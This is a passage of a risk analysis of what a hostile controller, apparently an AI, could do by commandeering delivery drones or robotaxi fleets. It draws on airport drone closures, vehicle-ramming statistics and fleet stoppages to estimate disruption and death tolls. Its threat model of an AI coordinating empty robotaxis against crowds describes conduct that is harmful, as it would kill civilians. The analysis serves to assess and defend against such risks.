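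Shortly after 9 p.m. on 19 December 2018, a security officer at a bus stop at Gatwick Airport, near London, reported two drones, one of them above the perimeter fence. The airport closed its only runway immediately. Six more reports came in within half an hour, five of them from police officers. Several times the next day, staff prepared to reopen the runway, but each time somebody reported another drone. Flights resumed at about 6 a.m. on 21 December, but another suspected sighting stopped them for nearly an hour that evening.

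The closure affected about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. *Dubai Airport Disrupted by ‘Unauthorized Drone Activity’* (Dobush, 2019) puts the disruption at 33 hours and the losses at about £50 million, or roughly £1.5 million an hour and £360 per passenger.

Police collected 170 reports and judged 115 of them credible, but nobody gave them a photograph or video of a drone. Within days a senior detective said there might never have been one. The chief constable was certain there had been, though he accepted that some later witnesses may have seen a police drone. Police investigated for 18 months, at a cost of £800,000, and found no culprit. In 2020 the journalist Samira Shackle suggested in the Guardian that the sightings were a case of mass panic, with people giving a sinister meaning to things that had always been in the sky.

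The lack of photographs doesn't prove that there was no drone, because a small drone is hard to film at night from far away. But the closure included a full day of daylight, and the airport was full of people with phones. The later reports are particularly weak evidence because people were already looking for drones by then.

### Copenhagen and Munich in autumn 2025

On the evening of 22 September 2025, sightings of two or three large drones closed the airspace over Copenhagen Airport for about four hours. This disrupted over 190 flights, 51 of which had to land elsewhere (Woodward, 2025, *Copenhagen Airport closed due to drone sightings*). Karryon's *Drone sightings disrupt Nordic airports, impacting tens of thousands of travellers* reports that the closure stranded around 20,000 people in Denmark. That is about a quarter of Copenhagen's average daily traffic, since the airport handles about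 30 million passengers a year.

At first, a senior police inspector described the drone pilot as "a capable actor" who seemed to be showing off, according to Daily Sabah's *Danish police probe drone incident that shut Copenhagen Airport* (2025). The prime minister spoke of the most serious hybrid attacks yet on Danish infrastructure (a hybrid attack is a hostile act short of open war, such as sabotage or hacking). Nine months later the police closed the case without a suspect. *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026) reports that they could neither confirm drone activity nor rule it out. By then, eight of Denmark's 12 police districts had reached conclusions about that month's sightings, and none of the eight could say with certainty that illegal drones had flown, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026).

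Denmark's Defence Command is more confident about sightings at its own bases. Its review, Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), covers nearly 200 reports from military units over two weeks. It finds that the reports varied in quality and some probably did not involve drones (one object could have been a glider). In several cases, however, soldiers' accounts and technical information did point to drones. Reports increased as the armed forces posted extra lookouts, and for the first week the forces labelled every report a "drone incident", checked or not. One evening, soldiers at a training area fired 43 shots at an object they believed was a drone. About 15 minutes earlier, someone there had spotted another flying object, which a flight-tracking service indicated was a commercial plane at 2,800 metres.

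Munich Airport closed on two consecutive evenings that October. The first closure led to 17 cancellations and 15 diversions and stranded roughly 3,000 passengers overnight, according to DroneXL (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that federal police searched with helicopters and found no sign of a drone. Flights resumed at 5 a.m. The second closure affected about 6,500 passengers. The airport closed again for about an hour in 2026, which led to 33 cancellations and 114 delays, and again nobody recovered a drone.

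Sightings also interrupted flights at Oslo, Aalborg, Billund, Berlin, Brussels and Liège in autumn 2025, mostly for a few hours or less.

### An armed drone at Leipzig/Halle in August 2026

The most serious case of 2026 definitely involved a drone. Shortly before midnight on 4 August, someone sighted a flying object near Leipzig/Halle, a German cargo hub that NATO armies also use. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Drone with Explosives Found at German Airport* (2026) reports that the airport closed both runways and that an employee had found a drone with an explosive charge near a parked Ukrainian cargo plane. ASIS International's *Drone Armed With Explosives Prompts German Airport Shutdown* (2026) reports that the charge weighed 800 grams, about a third of what an MK30 can carry, and that a faulty detonator kept it from exploding.

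A DHL cargo plane also hit something in the air that night and landed in Hanover with minor damage. ABC News' *German airport resumes operations after drone with explosive device found* (2026) describes the object as a second drone, while ASIS International calls it unidentified and says the authorities were still looking for its parts. Flights resumed partly on 5 August and fully on 6 August.

| Airport | Length | Flights affected | Passengers affected | Estimated cost | Drone confirmed? |
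|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatwick, December 2018 | 33 hours | about 1,000 | 140,000 | £50 million | No |
| Copenhagen, September 2025 | about 4 hours | over 190 | about 20,000 | £7 million | No |
| Munich, October 2025 | two evenings | 32 on the first | about 9,500 | £3.4 million | No |
| Leipzig/Halle, August 2026 | overnight, then partial service until 6 August | several diversions | no figure | no figure | Yes, with explosives |

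The costs for Copenhagen and Munich are rough estimates because they use Gatwick's figure of £360 per passenger. Gatwick's passengers were travelling just before Christmas, and many waited much longer than those at the other two airports.

The armed drone at Leipzig/Halle disrupted far fewer people than the unconfirmed drones at Gatwick, partly because Leipzig/Halle mostly handles cargo. Another reason is that police at Leipzig/Halle had an object they could find, make safe and remove, and police at Gatwick did not.

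### Why an unarmed drone stops an airport

A drone is dangerous to an aeroplane mainly because the aeroplane is moving fast. An airliner takes off or lands at roughly 75 metres per second. Relative to the airliner, a fully loaded MK30 hovering in its path has:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 37.8 \times 75^2 \approx 106{,}000 \text{ J}$$

This is six times the energy the same drone has at its own cruising speed. Aircraft makers design for collisions with birds, but the heaviest bird in regulators' engine tests weighs about 3.6 kilograms, a tenth as much as an MK30, and has no metal motors or battery. Most hobby drones are much lighter than an MK30, and the DHL plane landed safely, so a collision would not necessarily cause a crash. Air traffic controllers usually don't know the size of a drone reported in the dark.

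Airports also have difficulty confirming that a drone has gone. A stalled car stays where people can see it and tow it away, but a drone can leave unnoticed, and if the sighting was mistaken, there is no drone to find. Airport radar is designed to follow aircraft and easily misses small objects near the ground. The Danish review found that even the armed forces lacked equipment to measure the distance to an object and record it in daylight and darkness. They also lacked a clear idea of how much drone activity was normal over their bases, so they couldn't tell whether it had increased.

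Shooting down drones at an airport is rarely an option. Copenhagen police decided against it because of the passengers, parked planes and nearby fuel depots. Jamming doesn't always work. Danish soldiers tried it on suspected drones over an air base and saw no effect. Soldiers who help at a civilian airport in Denmark work under police command, and the defence minister must approve any police powers they need to use force.

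Safety rules and incentives therefore favour closing the runway. Delay is expensive but limited, while a crash could kill hundreds of people. Suppose that a crash would cost £500 million in lives and property, and that an hour's closure costs £1.5 million, as at Gatwick. Closing for that hour is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is above:

$$\frac{1.5}{500} = 0.3\%$$

A drone hovering beside a runway might well meet this standard. An uncertain report of a distant light probably wouldn't, so some of the long closures may have been excessive. But officials know that people would blame them far more for a crash than for a delay. Britain's aviation regulator also treated the Gatwick closure as an "extraordinary circumstance", so airlines owed passengers no compensation for it.

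Some recent closures have been much shorter. Reagan National Airport in Washington stopped flights for about 20 minutes in September 2026 (Cooper, 2026, *Flights stopped at Washington, DC, area airport as unauthorized drone appears*). The previous month, Malaga suspended landings for about 50 minutes because of an object near a runway (Miranda, 2026, *Malaga Airport diverts several flights due to unidentified drone*). Airports may have become quicker to reopen, or these sightings may have been brief.

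### Large losses from very little

If two drones costing £5,000 each had closed Gatwick, the losses would have been 5,000 times their combined price. That is higher than the ratio of at least 1,500 for Operation Spiderweb, and closing the airport required no explosives, smuggling or trained operators. If there were no drones, a few mistaken reports caused all the losses.

Anyone with a hobby drone can already cause this kind of disruption, so commandeering hundreds of drones adds little at a single airport.

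The losses were also temporary. The runways, planes and terminals at Gatwick, Copenhagen and Munich were intact when flights resumed, whereas the bombers that burned at Olenya and Belaya were permanently lost. Among the cases in the table, only the DHL plane was physically damaged, and only slightly. The Gatwick closure affected 0.3% of the about 46 million passengers the airport handled in 2018.

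Authorities responded by buying equipment and changing rules. Gatwick spent £5 million on protection within weeks and installed a permanent anti-drone system in November 2019. Heathrow followed two months later. In 2019 Britain also extended the zone around airports where drones need permission to fly, from one kilometre to as much as five. Denmark has started a military programme that combines microphones, radio sensors and cameras to detect drones, with jammers and interceptor drones to stop them.

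Detection equipment can cause closures as well as shorten them. After the Gatwick closure, the British Airline Pilots' Association pointed out that if drones came back, the new equipment would detect them and the airport would close again. The equipment is most useful for dismissing false reports and confirming that a real drone has left.

### Whether a fleet could keep an airport closed

A commandeered delivery fleet could probably prolong a closure by some hours. If each new sighting kept a runway shut for an hour, 24 sightings a day would keep it shut continuously, and a busy hub makes more deliveries than that. Repeated closures already happen. Meduza's *Luxembourg’s only airport halted flights for hours after ‘unauthorized drones’ were detected* (2026) reports that the airport shut for several hours on 18 September 2026. BOM DIA's *Drones voltam a perturbar aeroportos europeus* (2026)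 reports 17 diverted flights and more than 1,800 affected passengers at the airline Luxair alone. The airport closed again three days later, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Airport Closes Again Following Drone Sightings* (2026).

However, a delivery fleet would be much easier to stop than an unknown pilot. The police at Gatwick didn't know who was flying, from where, or with how many drones, whereas Amazon knows where its hubs are and how many aircraft each one holds. Once employees disconnected the chargers, most drones would be on the ground within an hour, since even a Zipline P2 takes about half an hour to fly its maximum distance between docks. A few might land elsewhere with some power left. Staff could then count the aircraft, which would give the airport better grounds for reopening than Gatwick had.

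Aviation authorities could also ground all lawful drones. Denmark banned civilian drone flights for five days while European leaders met in Copenhagen (Silk, 2025, *Denmark bans civil drones after more sightings*). A hostile controller would ignore such a ban, but with lawful drones grounded, fewer innocent flights would cause alarm. People could still mistake stars and planes for drones. Danish police received more than 500 reports in a single day in September 2025.

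Grounding delivery drones costs much less than closing an airport. Walmart's customers receive nearly 10,000 drone deliveries a day. If each were worth £20 to the company and the customer combined, a day's grounding would cost about £200,000, the same as eight minutes of the Gatwick closure.

A large fleet's main advantage is that it could cause alarm at many airports on the same evening, leaving diverted planes with fewer places to land. Widespread airport closures have happened before. In April 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days and stopped roughly 100,000 flights. The losses were enormous, but governments kept functioning and people travelled by train, road and sea.

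To keep airports closed for longer, a hostile controller would need a safe place to launch from, which delivery drones lack. Moscow has come closer to prolonged closures than most cities because Ukraine can send more long-range drones each night from territory it controls. In May 2026, after a ceasefire broke down, disruption at Moscow's airports continued into a third day and passengers slept on terminal floors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow’s airports experience largest aviation disruption of 2026 after Russia breaks ceasefire* (2026).

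## Vehicle-ramming attacks and what they imply for robotaxis

A robotaxi can kill people without carrying explosives. It weighs about two tonnes and moves at the speed of traffic, and drivers have used ordinary cars and trucks to attack crowds for decades.

The Mineta Transportation Institute at San José State University keeps a detailed record of vehicle-ramming attacks. In *Update on Vehicle Rammings*, Jenkins and Butterworth (2025) counted 27 attacks worldwide between November 2024 and July 2025, with 76 deaths, or 2.8 per attack. If each of 4,000 robotaxis killed that many people, about 11,000 would die. Whether that figure is believable depends on which attacks produced the average and how closely a commandeered fleet would resemble them.

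### Counting attacks and deaths

Jenkins and Butterworth include attacks meant to terrorise the general public, whether planned or impulsive. They generally leave out drivers who ran down people they knew, road rage against other vehicles, and attacks on officials or soldiers. They also leave out incidents in which drivers drove into Black Lives Matter protests in the United States in 2020. They considered 43 of these incidents non-accidental, and in almost all of them the driver pushed into the crowd at less than full speed to intimidate people. The one clear death was a protester whom a driver shot.

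These choices affect the average, and so does the period covered. The institute recorded 270 attacks worldwide between 2013 and 2025, which killed 480 people and injured 2,757, an average of 1.8 deaths and 10.2 injuries per attack. The institute's previous study, *Smashing Into Crowds* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2019), found an average of 2.6 deaths, but it went back to 1963 and covered only 184 attacks.

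The averages also differ greatly between countries. The 20 attacks in China since 2013 killed 163 people, or about eight each, though minor incidents there may go unreported. The 85 attacks in the United States killed 56 people, 14 of them in one attack in New Orleans. The other 84 attacks killed 42 people, so at least half of those attacks killed nobody.

### From Nice to Liverpool

A few attacks account for a large share of the deaths. On 14 July 2016 a man drove a 19-tonne truck through a crowd gathered for fireworks in Nice, killing 86 people. France's other recorded attacks since 2013 killed two people in total.

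| Attack | Vehicle | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, July 2016 | 19-tonne truck | 86 | at least 450 |
| Berlin, December 2016 | large truck | 12 | over 50 |
| Zhuhai, November 2024 | car | at least 35 | 43 |
| Magdeburg, December 2024 | car | 6 | nearly 300 |
| New Orleans, January 2025 | pickup truck | 14 | 57 |
| Vancouver, April 2025 | car | 11 | 32 |
| Liverpool, May 2025 | minivan | 0 | over 50 |
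| Los Angeles, July 2025 | small car | 0 | at least 37 |

In the Zhuhai attack, in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong, a driver hit people exercising at a sports stadium. Soon afterwards, Chinese police reported 35 deaths. Jenkins and Butterworth attribute slightly more than half of their 76 deaths to this attack, which would be about 39. The other 26 attacks of the period average 1.4 deaths each.

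Heavy vehicles are generally deadlier, but it is unclear by how much because the institute publishes no average by vehicle type. The nearest substitute is its data on rented vehicles, which are often vans or trucks. In Jenkins and Butterworth's 2019 study, rented vehicles accounted for 5% of attacks and 29% of deaths, or roughly nine attacks and 140 deaths. Excluding the Nice attack, attacks with rented vehicles killed an average of nearly seven people, compared with two for attacks with all other vehicles. Part of the difference must come from planning, since people who rent a vehicle for an attack have thought about it in advance.

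A robotaxi's lower weight would not necessarily make a ramming attack less deadly than one with a truck. In Zhuhai, an ordinary car killed more people than the large truck did in Berlin. The electric pickup used in New Orleans weighed roughly three tonnes, closer to the weight of a robotaxi than to that of the truck used in Nice. In Liverpool, however, a driver took a minivan into a dense crowd of football supporters and killed nobody.

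### Today's robotaxi fleets

The largest American operator is Waymo, which like Wing belongs to Alphabet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's November recalls appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The company's own recall filing in May (Waymo, 2026) listed 3,791 vehicles capable of driving without a person. A June letter from the federal road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026) listed 3,871 vehicles with one generation of Waymo's driving system.

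Two Chinese companies publish comparable numbers in stock-exchange announcements: Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) and WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

| Operator | Robotaxis | Date | Where they drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 | November 2026 | 15 American metropolitan areas |
| Pony AI | 2,768 | 30 September 2026 | mainly large Chinese cities, including over 1,000 km² of Guangzhou |
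| WeRide | over 2,300 | 31 October 2026 | China, the Middle East (about 600 cars) and Europe |

Together they have about 9,600 cars. Pony AI aims to have 3,500 by the end of 2026. Baidu, another Chinese operator, had more than 1,000 in 2025. Tesla also runs a robotaxi service, but most of its rides still had a safety driver in May 2026, according to Electrek (2026).

Most robotaxis are medium-sized electric cars or vans weighing about 2 to 2.5 tonnes. The Jaguar that makes up much of Waymo's fleet weighs roughly 2.3 tonnes with its sensors. Robotaxis usually travel at 40 to 70 kilometres an hour on city streets. Waymo's cars have also driven on freeways at about 105 kilometres an hour, or 29 metres per second.

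In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several drove into construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market that had them (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). A hostile controller could ignore the suspension, so freeway speed is still a fair basis for an upper estimate of collision energy.

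Waymo's cars are spread over a wide area. Electrek put the service area at over 1,400 square miles (about 3,600 square kilometres) in May, when the fleet had about 3,800 cars. That is roughly one car per square kilometre, although the cars cluster where people want rides. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* puts the number of metropolitan areas at 15, which gives an average of about 250 cars each. A controller couldn't quickly move the cars in Phoenix to Miami.

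Robotaxis have the shared software that Brundage and colleagues warned about. In its May filing, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the same defect. Shared software also lets a company correct thousands of cars at once. According to Rivers, Waymo had solved one of November's two problems before it filed the recall. But a company can correct the cars this way only while it controls them, which it would not in the takeover scenario.

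### Driverless trucks and private cars

Driverless trucks could do more damage per vehicle. A fully loaded American articulated truck can weigh 36 tonnes, nearly twice as much as the truck in Nice. Aurora, an American company, began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025, and Pony AI says its newest truck has entered mass production. But these fleets are still small, with at most hundreds of vehicles on American roads, and the trucks mostly drive between depots on motorways, where there are few pedestrians.

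Private cars are light, but there are millions of them. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent the fix as a wireless software update. One percent of those cars would be about 20,000 vehicles, more than four times Waymo's fleet. Other manufacturers also sell cars with advanced driver assistance, and WeRide alone has delivered more than 100,000 such systems.

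A car that can receive software remotely can't necessarily drive itself. Many connected cars can update their maps or entertainment systems but lack the cameras and computers needed to follow a road. Those that can steer themselves are usually parked, often in a garage, or have someone in the driver's seat who can brake. These obstacles would reduce the number of cars a hostile controller could use, but not necessarily to a small number, since the cars would only have to move, not drive well.

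Robotaxis are the best-documented case but perhaps not the most dangerous one. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised since 2019 that private cars will be able to drive with nobody on board. If that happens, the number of vehicles that could be commandeered might grow from thousands to millions.

### The energy of a moving robotaxi

For a 2.3-tonne car at 29 metres per second:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2{,}300 \times 29^2 \approx 970{,}000 \text{ J}$$

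$$M_{\text{TNT}} = \frac{0.97 \text{ MJ}}{4.184 \text{ MJ/kg}} \approx 0.23 \text{ kg}$$

The car carries about 1 megajoule of kinetic energy, equal to the energy in 230 grams of TNT. This is 57 times the energy of a loaded MK30 delivery drone at cruising speed, but less than a sixth of the energy in a 1.5-kilogram FPV charge. At 48 kilometres an hour, a more typical city speed, the car's energy falls to about 0.2 megajoules.

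At freeway speed, Waymo's 4,488 cars would have a combined kinetic energy equal to about one tonne of TNT, or the explosive charges of some 26 Shahed drones. For comparison, about 38 Russian drones a day got past Ukraine's defences in November 2026.

Measured this way, a robotaxi fleet seems almost harmless, but the attack in Nice shows why that is the wrong conclusion. Jenkins and Butterworth put the truck's speed at about 55 miles an hour, or 24.6 metres per second:

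$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 19{,}000 \times 24.6^2 \approx 5.7 \text{ MJ}$$

The kinetic energy of the truck used in the 2016 Nice attack equaled that of 1.4 kilograms of TNT, slightly less than the charge on one FPV drone. The truck killed 86 people in a few minutes. Short-range drones killed 111 civilians across Ukraine in July 2026, the worst month on record.

The TNT figure understates the danger to people because killing a pedestrian takes only a small part of a vehicle's energy, and the engine replaces the energy lost in each collision. The 5.7 megajoules is the truck's energy at one moment, not the total it delivered over its route.

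The low energy figure is a better guide to the damage a car can do to buildings. A car can break through a shopfront and injure the people behind it, but it rarely brings down a building, and a thick concrete wall will stop it. Fire is a partial exception, because a full 90-kilowatt-hour car battery stores 324 megajoules, more than 300 times the car's kinetic energy at freeway speed. But a battery fire releases its energy over many minutes, and most crashes don't cause one.

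Soldiers are also much harder to hurt than a festival crowd, because they are armed and many work behind gates or in armoured vehicles. Jenkins and Butterworth list eight rammings in Israel and the Palestinian Territories that targeted soldiers, police or their checkpoints. Together these attacks killed one person and injured ten. Eight attacks is a small sample, but this fits the broader pattern that rammings kill mostly unprotected people who don't see the vehicle coming. A robotaxi fleet could kill many civilians while doing little harm to a country's army.

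### Multiplying the fleet by the average

The estimate of 11,000 deaths comes from a single multiplication:

$$4{,}000 \times \frac{76}{27} \approx 11{,}000$$

Using all 4,488 of Waymo's cars would raise it to about 12,600. Changing the average makes a much larger difference.

| Attacks used for the average | Deaths per attack | Result for 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, November 2024 to July 2025 | 2.8 | about 11,000 |
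| Worldwide, 2013–2025 | 1.8 | 7,100 |
| Developed countries, 2013–2025 | 1.6 | 6,400 |
| Ordinary streets in developed countries, 2013–2025 | 0.8 | 3,400 |
| United States, 2013–2025 | 0.7 | 2,600 |

The nine-month average gives the highest result mainly because the period includes the Zhuhai attack. Waymo's driverless service is in American cities, so the American average is a better starting point for it. Using that average reduces the estimate by three quarters, before accounting for how a robotaxi fleet would differ from the recorded drivers.

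Even the lower averages are probably somewhat too high. As Jenkins and Butterworth note, many rammings get little press coverage, and an attack that hurts nobody is the easiest to miss. The recorded deaths also include some that attackers caused with guns or knives during or after the ramming, and an empty car carries no attacker to use them.

### Why 11,000 is probably too high

Many of the recorded drivers sought out crowds. In developed countries, 29% of attacks took place at public gatherings or on pedestrianised streets, but these accounted for 77% of the deaths. A city has only a few dense crowds at any time, so thousands of robotaxis could not each find a different one. Most would be on ordinary streets or parked at a depot, possibly in the middle of the night. Some would have passengers inside, and others would be stuck in traffic.

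More and more places where crowds gather have barriers. A common American standard tests whether a barrier can stop a 6.8-tonne truck travelling at 80 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the truck has 1.7 megajoules of kinetic energy, nearly twice as much as a robotaxi at freeway speed. Concrete blocks, parked lorries and raised kerbs also help, even if they only slow a car or make it turn.

Jenkins, quoted in Mineta Transportation Institute's *Rising Vehicle Ramming Threats Pose Ongoing Continuing Risk, New Report Warns* (2025), says stronger protection at public events has probably helped keep deaths from rising as fast as attacks. He also credits the absence of another attack like Nice, and the data can't show how much each contributed. Barriers protect only the places that have them. New Orleans was replacing the bollards on Bourbon Street when a driver attacked people there, and the car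 in Liverpool got into an area that police had closed to traffic.

The largest correction is for people taking shelter. The victims of the recorded attacks had almost no warning, and most attacks ended before anybody outside the street had heard of them. If hundreds of cars in one city began hitting people, residents would know within minutes and could go indoors or upstairs. The average for a car's first minute therefore can't be applied to its tenth minute, when the pavements would be nearly empty.

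A collision can also disable the car by bursting a tyre, breaking a sensor or jamming a wheel, and a car that hits a lamp post at speed is unlikely to move again. Every wreck narrows the road for the cars behind it.

### Why it could be too low

The recorded attacks happened one at a time, with a city's whole emergency service free to respond to each. At the American average of 4.8 injuries per attack, 4,000 cars would injure about 19,000 people within an hour or so, or well over 1,000 in each of 15 metropolitan areas. Hospitals couldn't treat everyone promptly, and ambulances would have to travel on the same streets as the cars, so some people who would have survived an isolated attack would die.

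Police can end an ordinary attack by shooting or arresting the driver, as they did in Nice and New Orleans, but a robotaxi has no driver, so they would have to disable or block each vehicle. Rivers reports that one of the November recalls concerned Waymo cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled with their hands. A hostile controller would ignore such signals on purpose.

Risk to the driver may also explain why rammings are rare even though almost everyone can get a car. Of the 350 attackers in the institute's records, 96 died, or 27%, and survivors can expect many years in prison. Jenkins and Butterworth contrast this with the airline hijackings of 1968 and 1969, when none of the 225 hijackers died and the tactic spread rapidly. An AI that sends an empty car risks neither death nor prison, which makes an attack more likely without making each car deadlier.

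The effect of planning is harder to judge. Many of the recorded drivers were mentally disturbed or acted on impulse, and Jenkins and Butterworth think some attacks could have been much worse with preparation. A capable AI would presumably prepare. It could choose the time and coordinate the cars, but it could not create more crowds or keep people outside once they knew about the attack.

For a fleet of Waymo's size, the reasons for a lower number seem stronger than the reasons for a higher one. Suppose half of its cars were in service and close to pedestrians when an attack began, and each killed as many people as an average American ramming:

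$$4{,}488 \times 0.5 \times \frac{56}{85} \approx 1{,}500$$

About 740 people would die if barriers and empty streets then halved the harm, or about 3,000 if overcrowded hospitals and better planning by the attackers doubled it. These fractions are guesses, and no comparable attack has happened that could test them. A reasonable range is several hundred to several thousand deaths, with 11,000 possible only if an unusually large share of the cars reached crowds before anyone could react.

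### Compared with road deaths and war

Traffic crashes kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States, or about 110 a day. At that rate, the estimate of 11,000 deaths equals about 100 days of crashes, and 1,500 deaths equals about two weeks. Worldwide, crashes kill around 1.2 million people a year, so 11,000 deaths is between three and four days' toll. People tolerate these deaths partly because they are accidental and spread out. They would react very differently to the same number of deliberate killings in one afternoon. Even 3,000 deaths would roughly match the toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

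Countries have lost far more people in war than a robotaxi attack might kill and still been able to fight. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians during the eight-month Blitz of 1940 and 1941, but Britain's factories and armed forces kept working. In Ukraine, the UN verified 2,957 civilian deaths from all weapons between January and October 2026. A robotaxi attack could kill as many civilians in an hour, or several times as many if the highest estimate is right.

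Military losses are much larger. Ukraine's drone branch alone aims to cause up to 50,000 Russian casualties a month. Robotaxis would cause almost no military losses, since few of the people they could reach are soldiers.

An attacker with bombers or drone factories can also keep attacking. A crashed robotaxi, by contrast, needs repairs, and people would block, unplug or disable the undamaged ones as they found them. The number of vehicles covered by Waymo's recall filings rose by about 700 between May and November, or roughly 100 a month. At that pace, replacing the whole fleet would take nearly four years, even if the company and its suppliers kept building cars after the fleet was stolen.

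## Stalled robotaxis and blocked streets

Robotaxis can also disrupt traffic just by stopping in the road, and on a narrow street one stopped car can hold up an ambulance. Fleets have already blocked streets several times by accident, so there is better evidence about this kind of disruption than about robotaxis as weapons.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sends a request to Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

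The cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply, according to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to depots. It resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

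Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as a queue at a junction. Of all the stops, more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, people had to retrieve the car manually.

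It is unclear how much of the congestion the robotaxis caused. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo mainly blames the dark traffic lights and adds that its cars got through more than 7,000 of them. That explanation is plausible, because police had to direct traffic at some junctions. But Waymo declined to tell city politicians how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't check it.

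The effect on emergency services is better documented. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. The most serious recorded harm therefore came from a few badly placed cars. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the city's emergency director complained that public safety officers were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis.

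### Flat batteries on 4 July 2026

San Francisco had a second large stoppage after the Independence Day fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that heavy traffic stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Many people lost phone service, and the bridge was closed. Some of the cars ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that one resident sat in traffic for two hours.

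Waymo has not said how many batteries went flat. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes a line of Waymo cars blocking a connecting road. Uber, which competes with Waymo, told the city that a few such obstructions can affect a whole road network when an area has few ways in and out. By 9 p.m., two thirds of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were moving at 16 kilometres an hour or less.

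Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that Waymo's immobilised cars had ultimately brought traffic to a standstill (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). The president of the city's Board of Supervisors called them only one part of a "stew of bad things", which fits the evidence better. More people had driven to the fireworks than the city expected, and the cars that ran out of charge were already in traffic. They then made the jam worse, because a software update could not move cars with flat batteries.

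### A prank and a set of false orders

Two other jams began when people misused an ordering system, without taking control of any vehicle. In July 2025, Riley Walz, a software engineer, got 50 people to order Waymos to a long dead-end street in San Francisco at the same moment. Nobody got in. Waymo charged each person $5 (SFist, 2025), and the cars left after about ten minutes (KFI AM 640, *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End*, 2025). The company stopped offering rides in the immediate area (Bedigan, 2025) until the next morning (Hong, *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, 2026).

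On 1 September 2022, somebody caused a traffic jam in western Moscow by placing false orders through Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, that sent drivers to the same area. *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow* (Holroyd, 2022) puts the number of drivers in the hundreds, while Yandex put it at several dozen. Yandex said the jam lasted less than an hour, according to VOI's *Moscow Traffic Concluding Hackers Call Online Taxis At The Same Time* (2022), but Forbes reported more than two hours. The hacking group Anonymous claimed responsibility.

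The Moscow cars all had human drivers, who could see the jam and leave once they had room. The false orders still worked because each driver saw only an ordinary booking.

### The Wuhan outage of March 2026

The clearest failure of a whole fleet happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped across the city. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), and a traffic officer cited by Reuters (2026) said the outage affected at least 100 cars. The cars stopped where they were instead of pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

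Some passengers waited up to two hours. Police, transport officials and company staff went out to deal with the cars. The police reported no injuries, although videos seemed to show that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), the engineer Zhu Xichan of Tongji University suggests that the cars probably lost contact with Baidu's central system and that the driving software was not at fault.

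| Incident | Cars | Duration | Effect on emergency services | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, September 2022 | dozens or hundreds, all with drivers | under one hour or over two | none reported | Yandex fixed the flaw and the jam cleared |
| San Francisco prank, July 2025 | 50 | about ten minutes | none reported | The cars drove away |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | 829 in the area | from about 5 p.m.; no published end | one ambulance delayed 40 minutes, firefighters blocked at two fires | Most cars drove on; people retrieved at least 63 |
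| Wuhan, March 2026 | at least 100 | up to two hours | police had to help with the cars | Police, officials and staff went to the cars |
| San Francisco fireworks, July 2026 | dozens | about two hours for some people | none reported | Traffic cleared and crews towed some cars |

### Why the cars fail together

Robotaxis fail together partly because they share software, a risk that Brundage and colleagues warned about. Waymo's cars tend to make the same decision at a dark traffic light, unlike human drivers.

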